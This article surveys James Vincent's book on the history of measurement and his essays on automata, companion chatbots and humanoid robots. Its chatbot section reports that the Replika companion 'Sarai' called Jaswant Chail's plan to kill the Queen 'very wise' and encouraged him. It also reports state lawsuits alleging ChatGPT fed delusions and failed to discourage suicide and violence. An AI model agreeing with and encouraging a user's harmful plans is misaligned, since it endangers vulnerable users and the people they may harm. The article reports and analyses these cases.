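1 kg = (h ÷ 6.62607015 × 10^-34) m^-2 s

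Before the change, physicists used the kilogram to measure the Planck constant. Now they use the constant to measure mass, and one way to do so is with a Kibble balance, which the British physicist Bryan Kibble invented in 1975. The operator hangs a mass from a coil of wire in a magnetic field, then adjusts the current I until the magnetic force supports the weight. This gives mg = BLI, where m is the mass, g the local strength of gravity, B the magnetic field and L the length of the wire. B and L are hard to measure accurately. So the operator removes the mass, moves the coil through the field at a known speed v and measures the voltage V that this produces, which is BLv. Combining the two results eliminates B and L:

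m = VI ÷ gv

Physicists can measure the voltage and current very precisely using two quantum effects that involve the Planck constant. They move the coil to find out how strong the magnet and coil are, but Vincent's feature presents this as a second way of producing the same pull.

The revolutionaries wanted units "for all people, for all time", and the new kilogram meets the second aim much better than the first. Robert Crease, a philosopher at Stony Brook University, told Vincent that it could make "access to standards depend on forefront technology and those who supervise it". When Vincent wrote his feature, only two laboratories had a Kibble balance that was accurate enough. net.wars' *Beyond Measure* describes the new arrangement as "still elite, but a much larger elite".

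The practical change has also been modest. NIST expected its balance to have an uncertainty of about 13 micrograms at first, compared with 3.5 for a comparison between metal prototypes under the old system. It also expected that the great majority of calibrations would still use metal weights. Since the change, its measurements have relied on a consensus value, a weighted average of results from several laboratories. The vote did, however, end the world's dependence on a physical object that could be damaged.

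### Fair weights and harmful targets

The people with the most to gain from standard units were often poor. French lords collected grain taxes in larger measures than the ones peasants used at market. Even an agreed unit did not always prevent cheating. Mind Tools' summary of the book for managers describes how a landlord could heap a bushel to the brim or shake it so the grain settled and more fit. Szalai's New York Times review, *Measuring civilisation*, cites the pinte, which held 0.93 litres in Paris and 3.33 in Précy-sous-Thil. Standard units made such tricks easier to detect. They also let strangers trade and scientists check each other's experiments.

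Governments also used measurement to control land. Roman surveyors divided conquered land into grids, which made it easier to tax, to hand out to veterans and to march across. In 1620 the English mathematician Edmund Gunter invented a surveyor's chain 66 feet long. Cromwell's government used it to parcel out land seized in Ireland, and settlers used it across North America. Vincent calls the chain an "essential tool of colonial violence", because a survey turned land that Native peoples lived on into lots that the government could sell. The chain made dispossession quicker and gave it a legal form. But dispossession also required soldiers and courts, and an accurate survey could have protected Native land if the government had wanted it to.

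His other complaint is that numbers can displace the thing they are supposed to represent. His mother, an English teacher, used to say of school tests that "you don't fatten a pig by weighing it". During the Vietnam War, the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, judged progress by the number of enemy dead. Vincent argues that this led soldiers to kill indiscriminately and to count every dead Vietnamese as an enemy. He traces a similar habit in business from Frederick Winslow Taylor, who timed each movement of a manual job to make workers faster, to Amazon's warehouses, where the company times tasks to the second. He had seen a mild version in online journalism, where there was pressure to keep producing stories people would click on.

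These are good arguments against bad targets, but they have little to do with whether units should be standard. An army can count bodies without an agreed unit, and people can use a standard kilogram without setting quotas. The collop is a better objection to standardisation, because a farmer who switches to acres loses information about the quality of the land. But a surveyor can record acreage and quality separately, and a buyer from another county would probably prefer that.

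Vincent himself recognises the difference. At the end of May 2022, when Boris Johnson's government proposed to bring back imperial units, he posted a long thread on Twitter, a copy of which survives as Vincent (2022), in *Weights and measures*. He called the plan a symbolic throwback meant to reassure the government's supporters. He did not oppose imperial units or want to banish pints from pubs, but he thought it right to phase the units out as habits changed, because a global system was "incredibly useful".

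He took opponents of the metric system seriously enough to go on a raid with Active Resistance to Metrication, a group that changes British road signs and signposts back to imperial units. He thought there was some truth in its claim that units are part of a country's heritage. He also traced its predecessors to the 19th century, when an American pressure group had a song called "A pint's a pound the world around" and some campaigners believed God had encoded the proper units in the Great Pyramid. He thought Britain and America had not gone metric mainly because they had spent so much on machine tools built to the old units, rather than because of such beliefs.

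He is more suspicious of numbers used to judge people. He told The Christian Science Monitor that writing the book had made him distrust statistics that only the company publishing them can check. He described the history of measurement as one of "increasing abstraction", in which people measure from further and further away and lose touch with the subject. Asked which recent innovation worried him, he named artificial intelligence. He was thinking partly of students' essays and partly of systems that predict who needs help or who will reoffend. He called these systems very dangerous because they take human agency out of the decision. A human judge with a table of reoffending rates can make the same mistake, so the danger depends a good deal on whether anyone can overrule the prediction.

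Even so, Vincent is a keen measurer himself, with "lots of checklists". He concludes that measures should serve people and not the other way round. Few would disagree, but this doesn't settle the harder question of which measures to give up.

### Reviews and honours

Most reviewers liked the book very much. Szalai called it "quietly thrilling" and accepted its large claim that the story of measurement is the story of civilisation. Publishers Weekly (2022) gave it a starred review, and Kirkus Reviews praised its intelligence and wit. Dexter found it easy to follow even on quantum physics.

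The Metric Maven, a blogger who campaigns for the metric system, wrote the most critical review, *Beyond Measure The Hidden History of Measurement from Cubits to Quantum Constants*. He objects that Vincent gives the French all the credit and never mentions John Wilkins, the 17th-century Englishman who proposed a system of linked units, with length based on a pendulum that takes one second to swing. The omission matters because Vincent calls the metric system the most important event in the history of measurement. But the reviewer goes too far in accusing Vincent of presenting the system as if it came from nowhere, since the review itself quotes a passage in which Vincent traces the pendulum idea back to Galileo and mentions its supporters in England.

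Dexter noticed a gap in the book's coverage of Africa, the Near East and India. She presumably meant their later history, since the book has a good deal about ancient Egypt and covers Babylon. Mind Tools admired the research but doubted that the history was "hidden".

The book was one of five finalists for the Los Angeles Times Book Prize in science and technology, which went to Sabrina Imbler's *How Far the Light Reaches* (Los Angeles Times, 2023). The Economist named it one of its books of the year (Year-End Lists, *Best Books of 2022*, 2022). According to Vincent's biography at Science Friday, The New Yorker did too, and The Times made it science book of the year. The mathematics magazine Chalkdust shortlisted it for its 2022 book of the year, but it received none of the 230 reader votes (Chalkdust, *Beyond Measure*).

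## His essays on chatbots and humanoid robots since 2023

Since leaving The Verge, Vincent has written long essays that have more room for history and his own opinions than his news reports did. Three of them are about automata, companion chatbots and humanoid robots, which companies hope to put to work in places designed for people. In all three, he is interested in why people believe in machines that look or sound human, and in who profits from that belief.

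### Automata and belief

*Its Rolling Furious Eyes*, published in the London Review of Books in February 2024, begins with a clockwork monk sixteen inches tall, now in the Smithsonian. According to legend, Philip II of Spain commissioned it in thanks after the corpse of a friar, Diego de Alcalá, cured his son of a head injury. A spring turns a notched metal disc in the monk's chest, and the notches push levers that pull chains running to the limbs. Six gentle notches lower the jaw in prayer, and a sharp seventh produces the smack of a kiss as the monk lifts its cross to its lips. The monk rolls along on three hidden wheels while its feet paddle the air.

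Vincent wanted to know what pilgrims thought they were looking at when the Rood of Grace, a figure of Christ on the cross at Boxley Abbey in Kent, rolled its eyes and moved its hands and feet. In 1538 an agent of Thomas Cromwell, Henry VIII's minister, took the figure down and found "certain engines and old wire" in its back. The agent had the mechanism shown to the public, and a bishop in London urged a crowd to break up the figure and burn it. The reformers assumed that nobody who had seen the wires would go on believing. Vincent cites the historian Jessica Riskin, who thinks that earlier worshippers could see such an image as both mechanical and divine.

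He then compares these figures with modern humanoids, which he thinks companies use to encourage faith in a technological future. One example is Sophia, a robot with a lifelike face that Hanson Robotics of Hong Kong took to conferences and television studios. Ben Goertzel, the company's former chief scientist, told Vincent in 2017 that audiences couldn't follow an explanation of his software, but that if he showed them "a beautiful smiling robot face", they got the feeling that artificial general intelligence might be close. Vincent's other example is Optimus, Tesla's humanoid, which Elon Musk introduced in 2021 by having a man in a robot costume dance on stage.

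The comparison suits Sophia very well, since Goertzel more or less admitted it, but it suits Optimus less well. A company can put on a show and also build the machine, and Vincent acknowledged that Tesla had produced several working prototypes since the dancer. His practical objection was stronger. He pointed out that the most effective robot in most houses is the dishwasher, a waterproof box with jets inside that cleans dishes without mechanical arms. He thought it was unclear how many decades Musk's all-purpose worker would take.

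### Jaswant Chail and companion chatbots

On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, then 19, climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and announced that he had come to kill the Queen. In October 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison (Melley, 2023). Vincent opened his 2024 chatbot essay, "Horny Robot Baby Voice", with the case. *Chatbots* (Simanaitis, 2024) summarises it at length. Chail had exchanged more than five thousand messages with Sarai, a "girlfriend" on the companion app Replika. When he told it that he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it replied "That's very wise", and later assured him that he would be able to do it.

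The BBC News article *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen* (Singleton, Gerken and McMahon, 2023) presented Chail's case as drawing attention to the latest generation of chatbots. But Chail's conversations took place about a year before ChatGPT came out, so the model did not have to be very capable to encourage him.

Vincent begins explaining the appeal of companion chatbots with how little persuasion people need. Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him build ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot, over many months, but when she first tried it, she typed a few comments and then asked him to leave the room. A modern companion app has the further advantage of looking like any other contact in a phone, except that it answers unusually fast. Replika advertised partners who were docile, agreeable, empathetic, and assertive only as far as the customer wanted. Many such apps are free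 or cheap at first and then charge for more.

Vincent didn't claim that the chatbot had caused the crime. Chail had a history of mental illness and since he was young had heard voices, which he called angels. He believed that Sarai was one of them and that he and Sarai would be together after he died. Once he was in hospital and on antipsychotic medication, all the angels, including Sarai, stopped talking to him. This suggests that the illness had given the chatbot much of its power over him. But it doesn't excuse the chatbot's replies, because a human friend who called the plan wise would be partly to blame, however ill Chail was.

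Vincent concluded that "realness isn't a settled quality" and that a chatbot's messages can change minds "as any form of writing does". McCarty (2024) quoted this conclusion to an online discussion group for humanities scholars in *what chatbots chat you into*. In his mirror-test essay, Vincent mainly wanted to show that people were wrong to see a mind in the machine, but here he was more interested in what happens to them when they do. His comparison with other writing may understate a chatbot's influence, because a novel about an assassin is the same for every reader, whereas Sarai responded to Chail's own plan and answered his doubts about it.

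He also thought that companies exploited the instinct to invest emotion in machines, and many people who see some good in the products would agree. Quillette (2024) carried a more favourable account by a writer who had published a book called *Artificial Intimacy* and had found himself talking to a green-haired chatbot to get out of a slump. He wrote that men of his age often have too few friends. Their oldest friends live in other cities, and their social lives revolve around work, children and a partner's friends. A chatbot does not require the time that a new friendship needs. According to The Common Reader's *Artificial Intimacy*, designers also say that chatbots providing care do not burn out as therapists, clergy and social workers can.

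Sherry Turkle, who has long studied people's relationships with computers, replies in the same article that the chatbots "optimized for empathy and engagement did the most harm", because they overlooked paranoia and disordered thinking. Chail's case fits that description closely. But bad cases can't show how many other users felt better, or how many would otherwise have had nobody to talk to. Designers face a difficulty because the same agreeable manner comforts a lonely person and encourages a deluded one. A companion that could tell these users apart and disagree when it mattered would answer much of Turkle's objection, though it would be harder to build and possibly harder to sell.

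The number of people affected has grown a great deal. In 2024, Vincent reported that Replika had more than two million users. The Otago Daily Times' *Cuddling up to the computer* puts the company's more recent figure at over 40 million, but companies count users in different ways, so the two numbers may not be comparable. The same article cites a better guide from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which found that a third of the people in its British sample had used AI for emotional support or social interaction, and nearly one in ten did so every week.

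Complaints about general-purpose chatbots have also reached the courts. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more US states followed on 14 October, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and that it assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says that it has built strong protections for younger users and wants to work with the states. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. If they are true, the problem that Vincent described in a companion app also exists in a general-purpose chatbot.

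### Kicking Robots

Vincent went to see humanoid robots for "Kicking Robots", his Harper's cover story of December 2025. He described two of the companies in Vox's *Are humanoid robots all hype?* (2026). Agility Robotics makes warehouse robots with knees that bend backwards. Apptronik's robots are more general-purpose and have normal human proportions, so a visitor can look them in the eye. Vincent shook hands with the robots, played rock paper scissors, and very much wanted to kick one.

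Apptronik's staff refused and gave him a broom handle with foam taped to the end, he recalled in Science Friday's *What's The Reality Behind The Humanoid Robot Hype?* (2025). He prodded their Apollo robot cautiously until they told him to push harder, then thrust at its chest. It staggered backwards, swung its arms towards him as if for help, recovered, and trotted back to the middle of the room. Vincent was awestruck. He had been writing about such machines for years, and they had become much better.

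A shove is an informative test because Apollo's software had to respond to a push that nobody had programmed in advance, whereas a company can film a backflip repeatedly until the robot lands it. But the shove tests only balance, and a robot can stay on its feet without being useful in a kitchen. Vincent borrowed a term from Nvidia's director of robotics, "blind gymnasts", for robots that perform spectacular moves but cannot adapt to their surroundings.

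Vincent also warned Science Friday's listeners that a company may have edited the failures out of its video, and that a person with a virtual-reality headset may be controlling the robot remotely. These companies are looking for investors, so they show their best moments.

Getting near the robots was also hard. In *Human(oid) Potential*, an interview for Harper's, Matthew Sherrill noted Vincent's observation that technology executives had become cagier and sometimes antagonistic towards journalists during his ten years of reporting. Companies have some reason to be careful, since prototypes fall over and a clip of a fall will spread further than any explanation. But a reporter who needs permission to visit sees the robot the company chooses on the day it chooses, and Vincent's shove test took place under those conditions.

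Humanoid robots have continued to get better at moving since Vincent's visits. Understanding AI describes a martial arts routine that humanoids from the Chinese company Unitree performed with human dancers at Beijing's Spring Festival Gala in February 2026. In April a humanoid ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than any human has. These feats show that Vincent was right to take the robots' improvement in movement seriously. Neither shows that the robots could cope with an unfamiliar room, because the routine was fixed in advance and the race followed a known road.

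### The obstacles

Robots' hands have improved more slowly than their legs. Engineers can train a robot to walk largely in computer simulation, where it can fall over millions of times without damage. Handling a wet plate or a crumpled shirt is much harder to simulate because it depends on friction, how the material bends and how hard the fingers press. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) acknowledges vast improvements in the past decade but suggests that widespread use may require a return to fundamentals. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* blames a lack of the physical intuition people get from experience, not a lack of hardware.

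Robots could in principle acquire that intuition from data, and much of the industry is betting that they will. Companies hope for what they call a "ChatGPT moment". Language models became much better when developers gave them more text and computing power, and robots might improve in the same way. But people had already spent centuries writing that text, and there is no comparable record of how much force it takes to open a jar. Somebody has to produce that data, usually by guiding a robot through a task.

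The Norwegian-American company 1X plans to collect some of this training data by putting robot butlers in homes. People would control them remotely at first, and the recordings would be used to train AI to take over. The plan is clever, but customers would have to accept robots that cannot yet do the job to help train later ones. Vincent asked engineers inside and outside the companies whether more data would be enough, and got no clear answer. Some thought that scale would work as it had with text, provided that the data included touch. Others doubted that the methods would transfer at all.

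The disagreement was still going on in October 2026, when *Media Monitor* (2026) summarised a report by MIT Technology Review. The most advanced systems use vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. Developers train these models on human demonstrations. The models can perform complex tasks they were trained on but are very likely to fail at anything else. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics said the idea that more data would solve this was fundamentally flawed. His opinion carries some weight because his company sells humanoids and would gain from a breakthrough. Yann LeCun likewise argued that methods that work for language do not work for robotics.

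There is some evidence on the other side. The start-up Physical Intelligence reported that its π0.7 model showed signs of combining skills it had learned separately. It nearly managed to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, which nobody had trained it to do. Early language models were also unreliable at tasks they later did well. If robots can recombine skills in this way, developers won't have to record every chore in every kitchen.

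Reliability matters more for robots than for most software. If a robot gets each step of a chore right 99% of the time and any mistake spoils the result, it will complete a fifty-step chore only about 60% of the time (0.99^50 ≈ 0.6). A warehouse worker can pick up a dropped box and restart the machine, but a family that has to do the same at home might as well do the chore themselves.

Some mistakes by robots in the home would also be dangerous. In the passage that Longreads' *Kicking Robots* (2025) reprints, Vincent imagines a robot that hears a request for tea and pours boiling water into a baby's cup. Another washes a hamper of clothes with the cat inside. He contrasts these mistakes with chatbots' errors, which he says usually do limited harm. Chail's case, which he had written about a year earlier, shows that the exceptions can be serious. The general point is still sound, because a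 person can ignore a chatbot's bad answer but has no chance to check a robot's decision before it acts.

A humanoid can also do harm without making any decision. Factories can bolt an ordinary robotic arm to the floor and cut its power when somebody comes too close. A two-legged robot has to keep adjusting its balance, so it may fall if it loses power, and these machines are heavy. Vincent mentioned the risk to pets, and small children would face the same risk.

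A remote operator can handle an unfamiliar kitchen better than today's AI can, but can also see into the house. Vincent pointed out that a household robot would carry cameras, microphones and other sensors, and that technicians would need remote access to fix it. A hacker who got the same access could control the robot as well as see inside the house. Remote operation also changes the business case, because as long as each robot needs an operator, the company has moved the housework to another worker rather than automating it.

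Two of the most sceptical people in the article work for a leading maker of humanoids, Boston Dynamics. Scott Kuindersma called the claim that domestic robots will arrive within years "a very high uncertainty prediction". Marc Theermann, the chief strategy officer, was not sure the company believed in humanoids in the home "in the foreseeable future".

### The companies' case

The companies' main argument is that people have already built the world for human bodies, with stairs for legs and handles and levers for hands. A robot with the same shape could start work without anyone rebuilding the workplace. Vincent partly accepted this. Warehouse work involves squeezing down narrow aisles and lifting heavy things from low shelves to high ones, and he thought the human form was "pretty good for that". He expected humanoids to succeed in warehouses before anywhere else, because the tasks there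 are less varied and privacy and safety are less of a problem.

His dishwasher example weakens this argument less than it first seems to. A dishwasher washes dishes better than any pair of arms, but somebody still has to load it, empty it and put everything away. Specialised machines leave many small jobs like these to people, and designing a separate machine for each one may never pay. A mass-produced general-purpose robot might do them all. This argument about cost depends on the robot being both cheap and competent.

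The first condition looks more likely than the second. *My new neighbors are robots*, an article that cites Vincent's report, says that the cost of hardware for powerful arms and legs has plummeted in the past decade, and that the AI boom has given investors hope that equally powerful brains will follow. It cites a Barclays forecast that the industry could be worth $200 billion by 2035 in the most optimistic scenarios.

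Vincent suspects that robots are also given a human shape because it impresses people, including investors. On Science Friday he traced the attraction to ancient Egyptian statues of gods that people moved with strings, and suggested that something in human psychology makes us want to recreate our own form. He was speculating, and said he didn't want to psychoanalyse anyone. The suggestion also fits poorly with his automata essay, which warned against treating ancient and modern artificial beings as one continuous tradition. His point about investors doesn't depend on this history, because a dancing robot is more exciting than a wheeled box that carries shelves, even if the box moves more of them.

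### Robots at work

In December 2025 Vincent told Science Friday that factories around the world install about half a million industrial robots a year, mostly large arms that weld, paint and lift. He estimated that American companies had perhaps a dozen humanoids in factories, though this was only an order of magnitude because the companies said so little about it. He said Agility and Apptronik were putting in four or five at a time, and those weren't necessarily doing very useful work.

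He also thought news reports confused different kinds of robot. The programme's presenter asked about documents obtained by The New York Times, which described an Amazon plan to replace half a million warehouse staff with robots over the coming decade. Vincent replied that the vast majority of those robots would be low wheeled machines that carry shelves, and that humanoids would not take anyone's job that year or the next. His correction was fair but only partly reassuring, because the wheeled machines could still replace a great many workers.

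Humanoids had become more visible by May 2026. Vox listed some working as baggage handlers at airports, waste sorters and traffic police, and IEEE RAS's *Robots in Society, Business and Culture* (2026) described them running into gaps in the law. To judge how well the robots do these jobs, a buyer would also need to know how many boxes or bags a robot moves in an hour, how often a person has to step in, and what moving each item costs compared with using a human worker or a wheeled robot. Vincent had found the companies reluctant even to say how many robots were in use.

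In 2024 Musk said that Tesla's Optimus robot would be working in the company's car factories by 2025 and that Tesla would be making it for other companies by 2026. Prof G Media's *Why Tech Is Irrationally Obsessed With Humanoid Robots* found that no humanoids were doing meaningful work in Tesla's factories. In January 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's head, predicted that humanoids would match human ability that year. Nine months later, MIT Technology Review still judged them far from general-purpose.

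Tesla has nevertheless committed money and factory space. Shah (2026) reports in *They're coming for our bodies* that the company dismantled car assembly lines in Fremont, California, and converted them to make Optimus, aiming to produce a million robots a year. That would be twice as many as the number of industrial robots the world's factories now install annually. It is also more than Morgan Stanley expects the whole humanoid industry to have sold by 2030, although the bank forecasts about a billion humanoids by 2050.

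So far, the evidence supports Vincent's view of the next year or two, but his 2024 remark about decades is less secure. Robots' legs, motors and prices have improved faster than most people expected. The main thing missing is general skill, and researchers disagree about how to provide it. If more data or a better kind of model provides it, the new production lines could put large numbers of capable robots to work quite quickly. Otherwise, Tesla will have a factory that can make a million robots a year that move well but lack general skill.
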